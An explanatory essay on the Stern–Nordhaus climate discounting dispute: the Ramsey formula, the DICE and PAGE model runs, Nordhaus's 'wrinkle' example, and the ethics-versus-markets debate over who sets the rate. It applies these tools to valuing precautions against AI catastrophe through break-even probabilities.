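# The Stern–Nordhaus discounting dispute as a precedent for valuing AI catastrophe

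## What did Stern and Nordhaus disagree about?

The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed about how much people should give up today to prevent harm that would fall mostly on people not yet born. In October 2006, a team led by Stern, who is British, published a study of the economics of climate change that called for immediate, deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Nordhaus, a Yale professor who had spent decades modelling the climate and the economy together, replied that the urgency came from how the team compared the present and the future. Stern gave the wellbeing of future people almost the same weight as that of people alive now. Nordhaus thought the returns people demand on their savings implied that the future should be discounted much more heavily, in which case the best climate policy would start with modest emissions cuts.

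Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about the discount rate, a figure of a few percent a year, and about who is entitled to choose it. Both accepted that the planet was warming and that polluters should pay for their emissions. Anyone who tries to value a reduction in the chance of another large harm also has to choose a discount rate, including anyone asking what it would be worth to avoid a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

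### The Review and the reply

Gordon Brown, then the UK's finance minister, commissioned the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* in July 2005. Stern was head of the Government Economic Service and a former chief economist of the World Bank. A Treasury team did the work with academics as consultants, and the 700-page review came out on 30 October 2006.

The Stern Review's two most widely reported estimates were of the damage from climate change and the cost of avoiding it. Without action, climate change would do as much damage as losing at least 5% of the world's consumption every year, "now and forever", and the figure could reach 20% or more with a wider range of risks and impacts. Avoiding the worst of this would cost about 1% of world output a year, an estimate Stern raised to 2% in 2008 because the climate was changing faster than expected. The damage was so much larger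 than the cost of avoiding it that the case for action seemed clear. At the launch, Stern urged governments to "act now and act internationally", according to the press notice preserved as Resilience's *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006).

The 5% loss "now and forever" is the constant yearly loss that would be as bad overall as the losses in the team's model, which start small and grow over a couple of centuries. The team did not expect the world to be 5% poorer in 2007. To convert the uneven losses into a constant one, they had to decide how much a loss in 2150 counts relative to a loss in 2010. A different decision would have produced a different percentage from the same storms and failed harvests.

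Nordhaus made that decision differently. His model, DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), links economic growth to emissions, emissions to temperature, and temperature back to economic damage. The best policy in the model was what he called a "climate-policy ramp", with modest cuts at first and steeper ones over the following decades. The reasoning is that if ordinary investment pays well, the world can put most of its savings there now, grow richer, and pay for the steeper cuts later out of a larger income.

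The two policies lead to quite different concentrations of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The Oxford economist Cameron Hepburn, in an explainer for the magazine Resources, put Stern's recommended peak at 450 to 550 parts per million, while most earlier economic analysis had allowed about 700, with a far lower price on each ton emitted. Very little of this gap came from different readings of climate science. *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the debate by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, attributes it almost entirely to the discount rates.

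William Cline's *The Economics of Global Warming* (1992) had already combined a zero rate of pure time preference with a call for aggressive cuts, and Nordhaus had objected to it on much the same grounds as he later did to the Review. The Review drew a much larger response. Geoffrey Heal (2008), in *Climate Economics*, estimated that the year after it appeared had probably brought more economics papers on climate change than all the years before. Kenneth Arrow, Thomas Schelling, Joseph Stiglitz and Martin Weitzman were among those who joined the debate. Nordhaus won the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on climate. Gary Yohe (2026), in *Remembering William D. Nordhaus*, recorded that he died on 30 October 2026, twenty years to the day after the Review appeared.

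### What a discount rate does

Suppose a flood in a hundred years will destroy goods worth 100 units, and work on the riverbank today would prevent it. How much is that work worth?

One way to answer is to calculate how much someone would have to set aside today to have 100 units when the flood comes in a century. If savings grow at 1.4% a year, each unit becomes about 4 over the century, so the fund needs 24.7 units. If savings grow at 6% a year, each unit becomes about 403, so the fund needs only 0.25 units. These amounts are also the most it makes sense to spend on the riverbank today at each rate. A difference of less than five percentage points therefore changes the answer for the same flood by a factor of about a hundred.

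(These figures assume that growth compounds continuously, as most of the theory does. With interest added once a year they come to 24.9 and 0.29.)

Economists call the number that turns a future unit into its worth today a *discount factor*. Greaves defines it through a trade: it is the largest amount of consumption worth giving up now in exchange for one more unit at time t. If the discount rate r stays constant, the factor is

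R(t) = e^(−rt)

where e is about 2.718. The rate sits in the exponent, next to the time, and this is why long horizons magnify small disagreements so badly. Over a century, a benefit discounted at 2% is worth more than 54 times what it is worth at 6%.

The discount rate here excludes inflation and doubt about whether the flood will come at all, though people often fold both into it. The units are real goods, and all the rates in this dispute are after inflation. A flood with a one-in-ten chance of happening is worth a tenth as much effort to prevent as a certain one, but the probability already accounts for that, so including it in the discount rate would count the same doubt twice.

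### Discounting people and discounting goods

The discounting described so far applies to goods. Whether to discount wellbeing itself is a separate question, and much confusion about the dispute comes from treating the two as one.

The rate of *pure time preference*, written δ (Nordhaus used ρ), is the yearly rate at which future wellbeing counts for less only because it is later. If δ is positive, a headache in 2126 matters less than an equally unpleasant one today. Heal, who thinks δ should be zero, calls it "the rate of intergenerational discrimination" and compares it to valuing the wellbeing of people in Asia differently from that of people in Africa. Others think that some partiality towards the present is reasonable.

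A hundred dollars may well matter less in 2126 than today, even to someone who thinks a headache matters equally at either date, because people in 2126 will probably be much richer, and a hundred dollars does less for a rich person than for a poor one. The *consumption discount rate*, r, is the yearly rate at which we discount an extra unit of future goods relative to one today. It accounts for both the date itself and how rich people will be then.

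A zero δ does not make r zero. As long as the economy grows, someone who treats all generations alike will still discount future goods, as Stern did. But r can turn negative if people in the future are poorer than people today, because an extra unit of goods would then do more good later than now and should be valued more highly.

### The Ramsey formula

The relation between the two rates goes back to 1928, when the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey studied how much a nation should save. The derivation takes four short steps.

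First, write down what the planner is trying to make as large as possible. The standard choice is the sum of everyone's wellbeing over time, with later wellbeing marked down at the rate δ. If c(t) is consumption per person at time t, and u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from it, then each moment contributes

e^(−δt) × u(c(t))

for each person alive, and the total is the sum of these contributions over all times.

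The second step is to choose a shape for u. Both Stern and Nordhaus used the *constant-elasticity* form, u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), which becomes the logarithm of c when η equals 1. This form is useful because one small extra unit of consumption adds c^(−η) to wellbeing. With η = 1, a person who is twice as rich gets half as much wellbeing from an extra unit; with η = 2, they get a quarter as much.

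Third, compare an extra unit at time t with an extra unit today. The later one adds e^(−δt) × c(t)^(−η) to the total, and the one today adds c(0)^(−η). The discount factor is the first divided by the second:

R(t) = e^(−δt) × (c(t) / c(0))^(−η)

Fourth, let consumption per person grow at a steady rate g, so that c(t) / c(0) = e^(gt). Then

R(t) = e^(−δt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

Comparing this with R(t) = e^(−rt) gives the Ramsey formula:

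**r = δ + ηg**

Pure time preference δ discounts future welfare simply because it comes later. The growth rate g is a forecast of how quickly people will get richer, and it can be wrong. The consumption elasticity η converts that growth into a discount by setting how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people get richer. It is also partly a moral quantity, because it expresses how much more a hundred dollars matters to a poor person than to a rich one, which is the basis of the old utilitarian argument for progressive taxation. This makes η awkward for people who want to help both the poor and future generations. A high η gives more weight to the poor, but it gives less weight to future people if they are richer than we are.

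The derivation assumes that everyone alive at a given time has the same consumption, that all goods, from rice to clean air, can be treated as one, that the project is too small to change the growth rate, and that the number of people is fixed in advance. These assumptions are harmless for a local project such as a riverbank, but less so for one that affects the whole planet. Population drops out of the formula because an extra unit shared among twice as many people gives each of them half as much. The Ramsey formula therefore gives the value of goods for people whose existence is already settled.

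### Two sets of numbers

Stern took the *prescriptive approach*, in which economists choose δ and η on ethical grounds. He accepted the case for treating generations equally and set δ at 0.1% a year instead of zero only to allow for the chance that humanity might not survive. With η = 1 and growth of 1.3%, the formula gives 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%. The growth figure is an average across regions and thousands of model runs, so the discount rate also varied around 1.4%.

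Nordhaus took the *descriptive approach*, which requires choosing δ and η so that the model matches observed returns and savings. His 2007 version of DICE had δ = 1.5% and η = 2. With growth of about 2% a year, that gives r = 1.5% + 2 × 2% = 5.5%. Growth slows over time in his model, so r falls too. Summaries of his position vary a little for reasons like this. Greaves lists his 2008 figures as δ = 1% and r = 5%, and places his camp between 4% and 6%.

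| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Consumption elasticity (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth per person (g) | 1.3% | about 2% |
| Consumption discount rate (r) | 1.4% | about 5.5% |
| Worth today of 100 units in a century, at constant r | 24.7 | 0.4 |

Market data alone could not have given Nordhaus both δ and η. An observed return fixes r and a growth forecast fixes g, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. Nordhaus made this point himself against Stern. If the true return were 4%, Stern could keep growth at 1.3% and match that return either by keeping η = 1 and raising δ to 2.7%, or by keeping δ = 0.1% and raising η to 3. For a small project the choice makes no difference, because only r enters the calculation.

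The difference in δ explains only about a third of the gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's consumption discount rates, although accounts of the dispute usually present it as a quarrel about δ. The rates are 4.1 percentage points apart, and δ accounts for 1.4 of those points. The other 2.7 come from η and g, because Nordhaus expected people to get richer faster and thought that an extra unit of consumption loses its value faster as they do.

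Discounting the 100 units over a century shows the same thing. With Stern's numbers, people end up 3.7 times as rich, which cuts the 100 to about 27, and pure time preference then reduces that by a tenth. With Nordhaus's numbers, people end up 7.4 times as rich, and because η = 2, this alone cuts the 100 to 1.8, before applying pure time preference. If Nordhaus had adopted only Stern's δ, his rate would still have been 4.1%, nearly three times Stern's. In 2007 he objected to the combination of a near-zero δ and a low η, but accounts of the dispute tend to leave out the low η.

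### The same sum for an AI catastrophe

An estimate of what it is worth to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe is built much like Stern's comparison, with a probability added. On one side is the cost of some measure, such as a safety research programme or a delay in development. On the other is the amount by which the measure cuts the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the value of everything the catastrophe would destroy. The measure is worth its cost if

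cost < (cut in probability) × (present value of the loss)

Nobody knows the cut in probability with any precision, so it often helps to turn the inequality round and ask how large the cut would have to be. The *break-even probability* is the smallest cut in the probability of catastrophe that makes a given expense worth its cost:

break-even probability = cost ÷ present value of the loss

A reader who doesn't know whether a programme cuts the risk by one in a thousand or one in a million can still judge whether the break-even figure seems achievable.

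The discount rate affects the present value of a catastrophe's losses in two ways. First, the catastrophe lies in the future, so its losses have to be discounted back to today, as with the flood. Second, unlike the flood, a catastrophe causes a loss in every later year, and the discount rate determines how much those years add up to. If the yearly loss is constant and lasts forever, the total at the moment the catastrophe strikes is the yearly loss divided by the discount rate, r. That is about 71 times the yearly loss at 1.4%, and about 18 times at 5.5%.

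An invented example shows the two effects together. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion today, and the catastrophe it guards against would strike in fifty years and destroy $1 trillion of consumption every year from then on. At Stern's 1.4%, the loss is worth about $71 trillion when it strikes and $35 trillion today, so the break-even probability is 0.028%, or about 1 in 3,500. At Nordhaus's 5.5%, the loss is worth $18 trillion when it strikes and $1.2 trillion today, so the break-even probability is 0.86%, or about 1 in 116. If the measure cut the risk by one in a thousand, it would pass easily at Stern's rate and fall far short at Nordhaus's.

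Using r to value the prevention of a catastrophe is a problem because the Ramsey formula applies to small projects, which don't change the path of the economy, and preventing a catastrophe would change it greatly. Heal gives a rule for choosing between r and δ. If the growth path is given and the project barely changes it, the analyst uses r. If the choice itself changes the path, r can't be known in advance, because it depends on g, and nobody can know g until they know what happens. The analyst then has to choose δ, work out the wellbeing in each possible future, and compare the totals.

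Stern and Nordhaus differ less under that second method. Wellbeing fifty years away keeps 95% of its weight at Stern's δ and 47% at Nordhaus's, a factor of two, whereas their weights for goods at the same distance differ by a factor of almost eight. Their disagreement over η and g remains, but it now affects how much wellbeing the analyst thinks people in each future would have, and so how much there is to lose.

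## How much difference did a near-zero rate make to the numbers?

In his September 2007 review of the *Stern Review* in the Journal of Economic Literature, Nordhaus tested how much of the gap between his results and Stern's came from discounting. He changed only δ and η in his model, DICE. Stern's values raised the carbon price about tenfold. When Nordhaus kept δ as low as Stern's but raised η, the price returned almost exactly to its original level.

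### Three runs of one model

All three runs use the same climate science, cost of cutting emissions and damage from warming. For each pair of δ and η, Nordhaus computed the emissions path with the greatest total discounted wellbeing and the carbon price that would produce it. On that path, the price equals the *social cost of carbon*, which is the present value of the damage from emitting one more ton.

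| Run | δ | η | Carbon price in 2015, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's standard run | 1.5% | 2 | $35 |
| Stern's parameters | 0.1% | 1 | $360 |
| Near-zero δ, with η raised to match market returns | 0.1% | 3 | $36 |

A ton of carbon makes 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, so $35 per ton of carbon is about $9.50 per ton of carbon dioxide, and $360 is about $98. The lower price adds roughly 8 cents to a US gallon of petrol, and the higher price adds roughly 87 cents.

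The first and third runs look alike because only r matters for a change as small as one more ton of carbon, and Nordhaus chose η = 3 to make r match his estimate of the market rate. With growth of about 1.8% a year, r is 0.1% + 3 × 1.8% = 5.5%.

The planner in the third run gives a person born in 2150 nearly the same weight as one alive today, and still recommends a price of $36. This planner expects people in 2150 to be rich, and thinks that rich people gain little from an extra unit of consumption. So treating generations equally doesn't call for deep emissions cuts unless it comes with a fairly low η, slow growth, or damage much worse than DICE assumes. (The offset also needs someone richer to be there later, so it can't work for a catastrophe that kills everyone.)

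Raising η to 3 would also justify far more redistribution today than any government attempts, because a dollar would be worth 125 times as much to someone with a fifth of the income. Stern's team had already objected to η = 2 on these grounds. At that value the factor is 25, and Dietz, Hope and colleagues (2007) pointed out in *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* that a transfer from the richer person to the poorer one would count as an improvement even if 95% of it were lost on the way.

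PAGE, the model that Stern's team used for its damage estimates, shows a jump similar to the tenfold one in DICE. When Chris Hope, the Cambridge researcher who built PAGE, ran it with Stern's discounting, the average social cost of carbon rose from $43 to $364 per ton of carbon, a factor of about eight and a half. *Debating Climate Economics* (Ackerman 2007), a report for Friends of the Earth, gives the Review's own figure as $311 per ton of carbon. DICE and PAGE, though built by different people, therefore give similar prices when both use Stern's δ and η.

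### One per cent now or five per cent in a century

A second review in the same issue of the journal, Weitzman's (2007) *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, reduced the dispute to whether it is worth giving up 1% of the world's GDP now to avoid losing 5% of GDP a hundred years from now.

Before discounting, the benefit is five times the cost. GDP grows at g over the century, so 5% of it becomes a larger pile of goods, but we discount those goods at r. The benefit–cost ratio is therefore

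5 × e^(100 × (g − r))

With Stern's values, r is 1.4% and g is 1.3%, which gives a benefit-cost ratio of 4.5. On the critics' side, Weitzman used a "trio of twos" (δ = 2%, η = 2 and g = 2%), his rough guess at what most economists would accept. With these values, r is 6% and the ratio is 0.09, so each dollar spent buys about nine cents of benefit.

The ratio depends on the gap between r and g, and the Ramsey formula turns that gap into something simpler. Subtract g from both sides of r = δ + ηg:

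r − g = δ + (η − 1)g

When η is 1, the last term vanishes and the gap is just δ, however fast the economy grows. A 5% loss takes more from a richer world, but each unit lost matters less, and at η = 1 the two effects cancel exactly. With δ near zero, losing a fixed share of GDP therefore counts almost the same whenever it happens. Weitzman thought this was "stacking the deck" in favour of trades like Stern's.

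The trade passes as long as r − g stays below about 1.6%. It still passes if only one of Stern's parameters changes: raising δ to 1.5% gives a ratio of 1.1, and raising η to 2 gives 1.2. A slightly higher cost estimate would reverse either result. Changing δ and η together reduces the ratio to 0.3, and faster growth lowers it further. Setting δ = 0 with η = 3 and growth of 2% gives 0.09, the same as the trio of twos. This hand calculation shows the same pattern as the third DICE run.

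The calculation assumes that Stern's policy costs 1% of GDP and that the damage a century ahead is 5%. Weitzman doubted both figures. Most estimates of that damage ran from 0 to 3% of GDP, and he suspected that the policy would cost at least 2%. With damage of 3% and a cost of 2%, the ratio of benefit to cost at Stern's discount rate is only about 1.4.

Stern's team objected that the critics' faster growth, which raises r, would also bring more emissions sooner, so the damage shouldn't stay at 5%. Dietz and colleagues estimated that an extra percentage point of growth would probably quadruple the impacts by early next century. This is a fair criticism of the calculation, but with all three parameters set to two, the trade still wouldn't be worthwhile, because even four times the damage would give a ratio of less than 0.4.

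### How much came from the rate, and how much from risk

Stern's team denied that discounting alone explained its results. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, the team's last reply in the journal World Economics, Dietz, Anderson and colleagues (2007) ran PAGE with and without Stern's values for δ and η, and with and without uncertainty. For the runs without uncertainty, they set each uncertain quantity to its most likely value. For the runs with uncertainty, they drew the values at random many times and averaged the resulting wellbeing, so the worst outcomes pulled the average down. They expressed the results as permanent losses of consumption per person, in the Review's "now and forever" sense.

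| | Most likely values only | Full range of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 1.5%, η = 2 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| δ = 0.1%, η = 1 | 3.5% | 10.9% |

Dietz and colleagues concluded that neither change was enough without the other, because the worst risks lie far in the future and count for little unless future people's welfare is given weight. The table supports this, but it also shows that discounting made the larger difference. The change in discounting, shown down each column, multiplies the loss by about six on the left and ten on the right. The other change, shown across each row, multiplies it by about two at the top and three at the bottom.

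Ackerman gives uncertainty more weight, calling it comparable in importance to the discount rate. He is right when the changes are made one at a time, as in his comparison. Raising δ to 1.5%, raising η to 2, or leaving out uncertainty each lowers the loss from 10.9% to a little over 3%. But Nordhaus's position involved changing δ and η together.

Another result in the same reply is stronger evidence that r doesn't settle everything. The team varied how steeply damage rises with temperature. If damage rises with the square of the temperature, raising η from 1 to 2 cuts the loss from 10.4% to 3.3%. If it rises with the cube, the same change cuts the loss only from 33.3% to 29.1%. This is probably because climate change leaves future people poor in the worst runs, and a high η gives extra weight to losses that fall on the poor. A high η lowers the value of preventing damage only as long as future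 people stay rich.

The DICE result therefore holds for a world in which growth continues roughly as expected and one more ton of carbon changes it only slightly. Stern's team was making this point when it complained that its critics treated discount rates as if they could be chosen before knowing the growth path. Weitzman agreed that his two-date calculation left out the possibility of ruinous warming, and thought this possibility might justify some of Stern's conclusions after all.

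### The wrinkle in 2200

Nordhaus also tried to show that Stern's parameters led to absurd conclusions. He imagined that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will lower world consumption by 0.1% forever, starting in 2200, and asked how large a one-time payment people should make today to remove it.

Nordhaus calculated that the Stern Review's method would justify giving up as much as 56% of one year's world consumption, or about $30 trillion, to prevent a 0.1% loss of consumption in the future. Consumption per person would drop from $10,000 to $4,400 for a year, so that people two centuries from now could have $130,000 a year instead of $129,870.

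The figure is easy to reproduce:

1. With η = 1, wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption, so a loss of 0.1% lowers wellbeing by about 0.001 a year however rich people are. Growth drops out, as it did in Weitzman's sum.
2. If that loss began today and lasted forever, it would add up to 0.001 ÷ δ. With δ = 0.1%, this is 1.
3. The loss begins 193 years after 2007, so we multiply by e^(−0.193), which gives 0.82.
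4. Giving up a share x of this year's consumption lowers wellbeing by −ln(1 − x). This equals 0.82 when x is 56%.

With a δ of 0.1%, the future counts for about as much as a thousand years of present wellbeing. Losing a thousandth of consumption for a thousand years adds up to about one year's consumption. Because the loss doesn't start until 2200, discounting reduces that total, but by less than a fifth.

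(An earlier version of the example, which the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern* quotes, has a loss of 0.01% justifying a payment of 15%. By the steps above, that loss would justify about 8%.)

The Review's own estimate also depended heavily on the distant future. Nordhaus calculated that more than half of its damages "now and forever" fall after 2800. The PAGE model stops in 2200, and the team assumed that impacts level off after that. If the loss is a constant share of consumption from 2200, then at δ = 0.1% about 55% of its discounted total falls after 2800. Few readers would have guessed this from a headline about losing 5% of consumption. *An Even Sterner Review* (Sterner and Persson 2008), which was sympathetic to Stern's conclusions, noted that this way of presenting damage had apparently confused many people.

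Nordhaus then supposed there was only a 10% chance that the wrinkle exists. Stern's parameters still justify an insurance premium of about 8% of a year's consumption. Delaying the wrinkle's start from 2200 to 2400 lowers the premium only to 6.5%, whereas with δ = 1.5%, η = 2 and growth of 2%, the same delay would make the premium about a thousand times smaller. Raising the probability to 15% increases the premium to nearly 12%, so a small change to a guess about the twenty-third century adds about $2 trillion.

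Nordhaus worried that a low discount rate makes present decisions very sensitive to distant possibilities, and he thought this could be dangerous outside climate policy. A government that barely discounted the future might start a war now to prevent nuclear proliferation a century away, or because of a speculative technology three centuries away.

### Is the rate to blame?

Dietz and colleagues, members of Stern's team, conceded that with η = 1 and δ = 0.1%, the sum of wellbeing over all future time only just converges to a finite number, and that this "does lead to strong weight on future damages". They thought many people would find that weight appropriate and others would not, which is why they had published results for other values.

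The wrinkle has several assumptions built into it besides a low δ. Changing them one at a time, with the same formula, gives very different answers:

| Version of the wrinkle | Most worth paying today, as a share of one year's consumption |
|---|---|
| Nordhaus's version: δ = 0.1%, η = 1, loss lasts forever | 56% |
| The loss lasts 100 years | about 7.5% |
| δ = 0.7% | 3.6% |
| δ = 1.5% | 0.4% |
| δ stays at 0.1%, but η = 3 with growth of 1.3% | 0.02% |

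The last row shows that a near-zero δ produces the result only if η is also close to 1. Someone who treats all generations equally but thinks $130 means very little to a person with $130,000 would pay almost nothing to remove the wrinkle.

The δ of 0.7% in the third row could reflect extinction risk alone, with no impatience. Stern's 0.1% allows for roughly a one-in-ten chance of extinction within a century. As Dietz and colleagues noted, the astronomer Martin Rees put humanity's chance of reaching the end of this century at only 50:50, which is equivalent to 0.7% a year. If that hazard continued, an impartial planner would pay 3.6% to remove the wrinkle. The figure at Stern's rate is as high as 56% partly because the planner is so confident that people will still be around in a thousand years to suffer from the wrinkle.

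The result also depends on the assumption that the loss is permanent. If the 0.1% loss lasted only a century, it would justify a payment of 7.5% of world consumption rather than more than half, which is still a lot for such a small problem. Few real problems are known to last forever. The wrinkle would do so only if nobody born after 2200 found a remedy, even though they would be at least thirteen times as rich as people were in 2007.

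Much of the shock also comes from squeezing the payment into a single year. At Stern's parameters, the same sacrifice is equivalent to giving up about 0.9% of consumption a year for a century, or about 0.08% a year forever. Paying 0.08% a year to avoid losing 0.1% a year from 2200 onward is the same trade as the 56%, but it doesn't sound absurd, at least to someone who thinks that people in 2200 matter as much as people today. This suggests that we shouldn't put much trust in our reaction to the 56%, though it doesn't show that Stern's parameters are right.

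### Paying now or finding out first

Nordhaus's example also has a version in which people must pay for the repair today or suffer the wrinkle forever. But if the repair would still cost $5,600 per person in 2199, it would take only about 4% of a year's consumption by then, so even a planner with δ = 0 would wait.

Waiting helps still more in the insurance version. Suppose that by 2150 scientists will know whether the wrinkle is real, and that removing it then would cost the same 8% of a year's consumption. A planner who waits has a 90% chance of paying nothing. At Stern's parameters, the expected sacrifice is less than a tenth of what it would be if everyone paid now. A low rate makes a remote danger important, but whether we have to respond today depends on what we would lose by waiting and what we could learn in the meantime.

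Stern's team thought that delaying action on climate change would cost a lot. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere, so each year of waiting makes any limit harder to meet. Dietz and colleagues estimated that another 25 years of delay would raise the concentration from about 430 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent to above 500, making it very difficult to stay below 550. They also doubted that waiting would bring much clarity, since some research might widen the range of possible warming.

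Dietz and Stern (2008), in *Why economic analysis supports strong action on climate change*, compare the risks of acting too late and too early. Acting too late commits the world to damage that it can't undo, and in the meantime companies build power stations and other equipment that lock in further emissions. Acting too early may leave the world with expensive clean equipment that turns out to have been unnecessary. Dietz and Stern judged the costs of acting too late to be much larger. They presented this as a judgement about the costs, the values at stake and what people might learn, and it doesn't follow from setting δ near zero.

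Cutting emissions too little can do longer-lasting harm than cutting them too much, which supports their judgement. Damage from carbon dioxide can last for centuries, much longer than an unnecessary wind farm. In their first reply, Dietz and colleagues argued that governments could revise climate policy as evidence came in, and that the costs of cutting emissions were irreversible mainly for as long as the equipment lasted. The wrinkle lacks this asymmetry because waiting does not make it worse.

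Nordhaus's preventive war fails the same test. A war can't be undone if the technology turns out to be harmless, and much of the harm it does is permanent. A planner with a near-zero δ must also give that harm nearly full weight for centuries. Suppose a war leaves the world 0.1% poorer forever. At Stern's parameters, that loss is worse than the wrinkle because it starts two centuries earlier, so the war wouldn't be worth fighting even if it killed nobody and was certain to remove the wrinkle.

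But part of Nordhaus's worry remains. With a low rate, the case for or against a war depends heavily on uncheckable guesses about events centuries away, and a government that wants a war could pick the ones that favour it. A higher rate would remove most of those guesses from the calculation, but only by ignoring the people they concern.

### When the precaution lasts too

The point about lasting harm applies to precautions against AI catastrophe. Some, such as safety research or a short delay, involve a one-time loss of money or time. Others might cause the world to permanently lose some of AI's benefits, for instance if a ban were never lifted or countries lost the ability to develop the technology safely later.

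Suppose AI would raise the world's consumption by 1% forever. With Stern's parameters, losing this gain permanently is about a thousand times as bad as delaying it by a year, which loses about 1% of one year's consumption. With δ = 1.5%, η = 2 and growth of 2%, it is only about 29 times as bad. A planner who hardly discounts the future therefore has a strong reason to accept a temporary delay that lowers the risk of a permanent catastrophe, and an equally strong reason to make sure the delay ends.

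## Should a discount rate be set by ethics or read from markets?

Stern chose δ by ethical argument and Nordhaus fitted it to market returns, and each thought the other was using the wrong kind of evidence. The labels for their approaches, "prescriptive" and "descriptive", come from a 1996 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, by the philosopher Kelleher (2017), finds the labels imperfect because both camps recommend policies. Nordhaus described what savers do and also thought governments should act on it.

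### The case for treating generations alike

Stern argued that if a future generation will exist, it has the same claim on our concern as the present one. Ramsey took the same view in 1928. Even a δ of one or two per cent departs from this view more than the figure suggests. Dietz, Hope and colleagues (2007) call a positive δ "discrimination by date of birth", and calculate that with δ = 2%, someone born in 2008 counts for about half as much as someone born in 1973. At Nordhaus's 1.5%, a child born in 2100 counts for a quarter as much as one born in 2007, even if both have the same income all their lives.

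Market rates are weak evidence against impartiality, because people who save are mostly planning for their own lives. Someone's preference for consuming sooner doesn't show how much they think a stranger in 2150 matters. Quiggin's *Stern and the critics on discounting* (2006) adds that a person has about a 1% chance of dying in a typical year, so it makes sense to discount one's own future by about that much. A market of such people would seem to have a δ of roughly 1% even if none of them were impatient. This reason for discounting doesn't apply to a society, because it outlives its members.

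The people with the most at stake also take no part in the market, since someone born in 2150 cannot bid for a cooler climate today. Dietz and colleagues point out that there is also no market in which a generation collectively chooses how much to leave to the next.

Treating all generations equally determines δ but not η. Quiggin suggests thinking about η as a trade between generations. Average world income was about $7,000 a person when he wrote, and Stern's projections put it at about $100,000 in 2100. With η = 1, it is worthwhile for each person today to give up $70 if that adds at least $1,000 to each person's income in 2100. With η = 2, the gain must be at least about $14,300. People who agree that all generations matter equally can easily disagree about which of these trades is fair.

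Stern's team chose δ on ethical grounds but relied partly on studies of consumer behaviour to choose η. The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta called this mixture "neither good economics nor good philosophy" (quoted in Kelleher and Wagner, 2018, *Prescriptivism, Risk Aversion, and Intertemporal Substitution in Climate Economics*). In *Discounting climate change* (2008), Dasgupta argues that economists should derive a discount rate from a growth forecast and a view about how to share goods fairly between people, rather than treat it as a basic ethical principle or look it up in the markets.

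Someone still has to choose the numbers, and philosophers may have no special skill at it. Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, accepts that δ and η express moral judgements, but argues that knowing moral theory doesn't help anyone assign them particular values. For example, a utilitarian can explain why η matters without knowing whether it should be 1 or 2.

### What else the money could do

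One of Nordhaus's arguments is that, however much future people matter, we should want to help them as cheaply as possible, and cutting emissions may not be the cheapest way.

Kelleher illustrates this with a climate project that costs $100 today and produces $1,000 in environmental benefits in a century. At the 6% return used in the flood example, about $2.50 invested today would grow to $1,000 over the same period, so the project fails the comparison. Discounting the benefits at the market return builds this comparison into the calculation.

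Nordhaus developed the argument into what he called a fiscal policy experiment, with three steps:

1. The government adopts the emissions cuts that DICE recommends when its discount rate matches market returns.
2. It borrows enough to repay people for what the cuts cost them, so that nobody in the early decades consumes less.
3. The debt grows at the market rate of return until later generations, from about fifty years on, pay it off.

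Every cut in this programme earns at least the market return, so by the time the debt is due, the avoided damage is worth more than the debt. Later generations therefore gain without any loss to earlier ones.

Stern's programme fails this test because it also includes cuts with lower returns. Suppose one of these cuts costs $100 and its benefits grow at 2% a year, while the debt that finances it grows at 5.5%. After fifty years the benefit is worth $272 and the debt has reached $1,564, so the people who inherit both would be better off with neither. Nordhaus concluded that moderate cuts combined with more ordinary investment would leave later generations richer than Stern's policy would.

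Stern's side had two good replies. One was that nobody knows what investments will earn over a century. Dietz and colleagues noted that critics took their figures of 3% or 4% from private returns over the previous century, which leave out the damage investment does to the climate. The philosopher John Broome had made this point more sharply in 1992. If a factory's emissions harm people, its profits overstate what it adds to the world, so we need to subtract the harm before using its return as a benchmark. But the harm stretches over centuries, so we can't put a figure on it without already knowing how to weigh damage at different dates, which is what we were trying to learn from the market return.

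Kelleher considers Broome's objection decisive against using private returns as a discount rate. The objection has less force against the fiscal experiment, because companies in DICE pay a carbon price on the recommended path, so their returns already reflect the harm they do. But that carbon price depends on the discount rate, and the reasoning is still circular.

The other reply is that the experiment compares Stern's policy with an investment somebody would have to make. If the government drops the extra emissions cuts and people spend the money on holidays, later generations get neither the cooler climate nor the larger capital stock. What they lose then has to be weighed against the holidays, which takes us back to δ and η. Nordhaus's argument is strongest as advice to a government that controls total saving and would really put the money aside for a century. (Like the offset from a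 high η, it fails if nobody survives.)

Kelleher recommends accounting for opportunity cost separately from the discount rate. If a climate project displaces an ordinary investment, the analyst should count the lost consumption as a cost of the project, at the dates when people would have enjoyed it. The analyst should also count side effects such as emissions. This answers Nordhaus's legitimate worry about waste, but the analyst must still decide separately how to weigh consumption at different dates.

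### Whose values count?

Nordhaus also objected to who was choosing δ. In his review he accused Stern's team of taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner ...". He called this "Government House utilitarianism", philosophers' term for rule by an elite that follows a moral theory its subjects needn't know about or accept.

Weitzman made a similar complaint. He thought economists should distinguish their own preference for apples over oranges from other people's. Stern, and Cline before him, had relied on "philosopher-king" judgements about δ instead of trying to infer it from the behaviour of more representative people. He admitted that this would be hard, but thought a serious attempt would have made the results more convincing to the public.

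The complaint is somewhat persuasive because taxpayers pay for climate policy. If most of them care more about their grandchildren than about people in 2300, a government that taxes them as though they cared equally about both is overriding their wishes.

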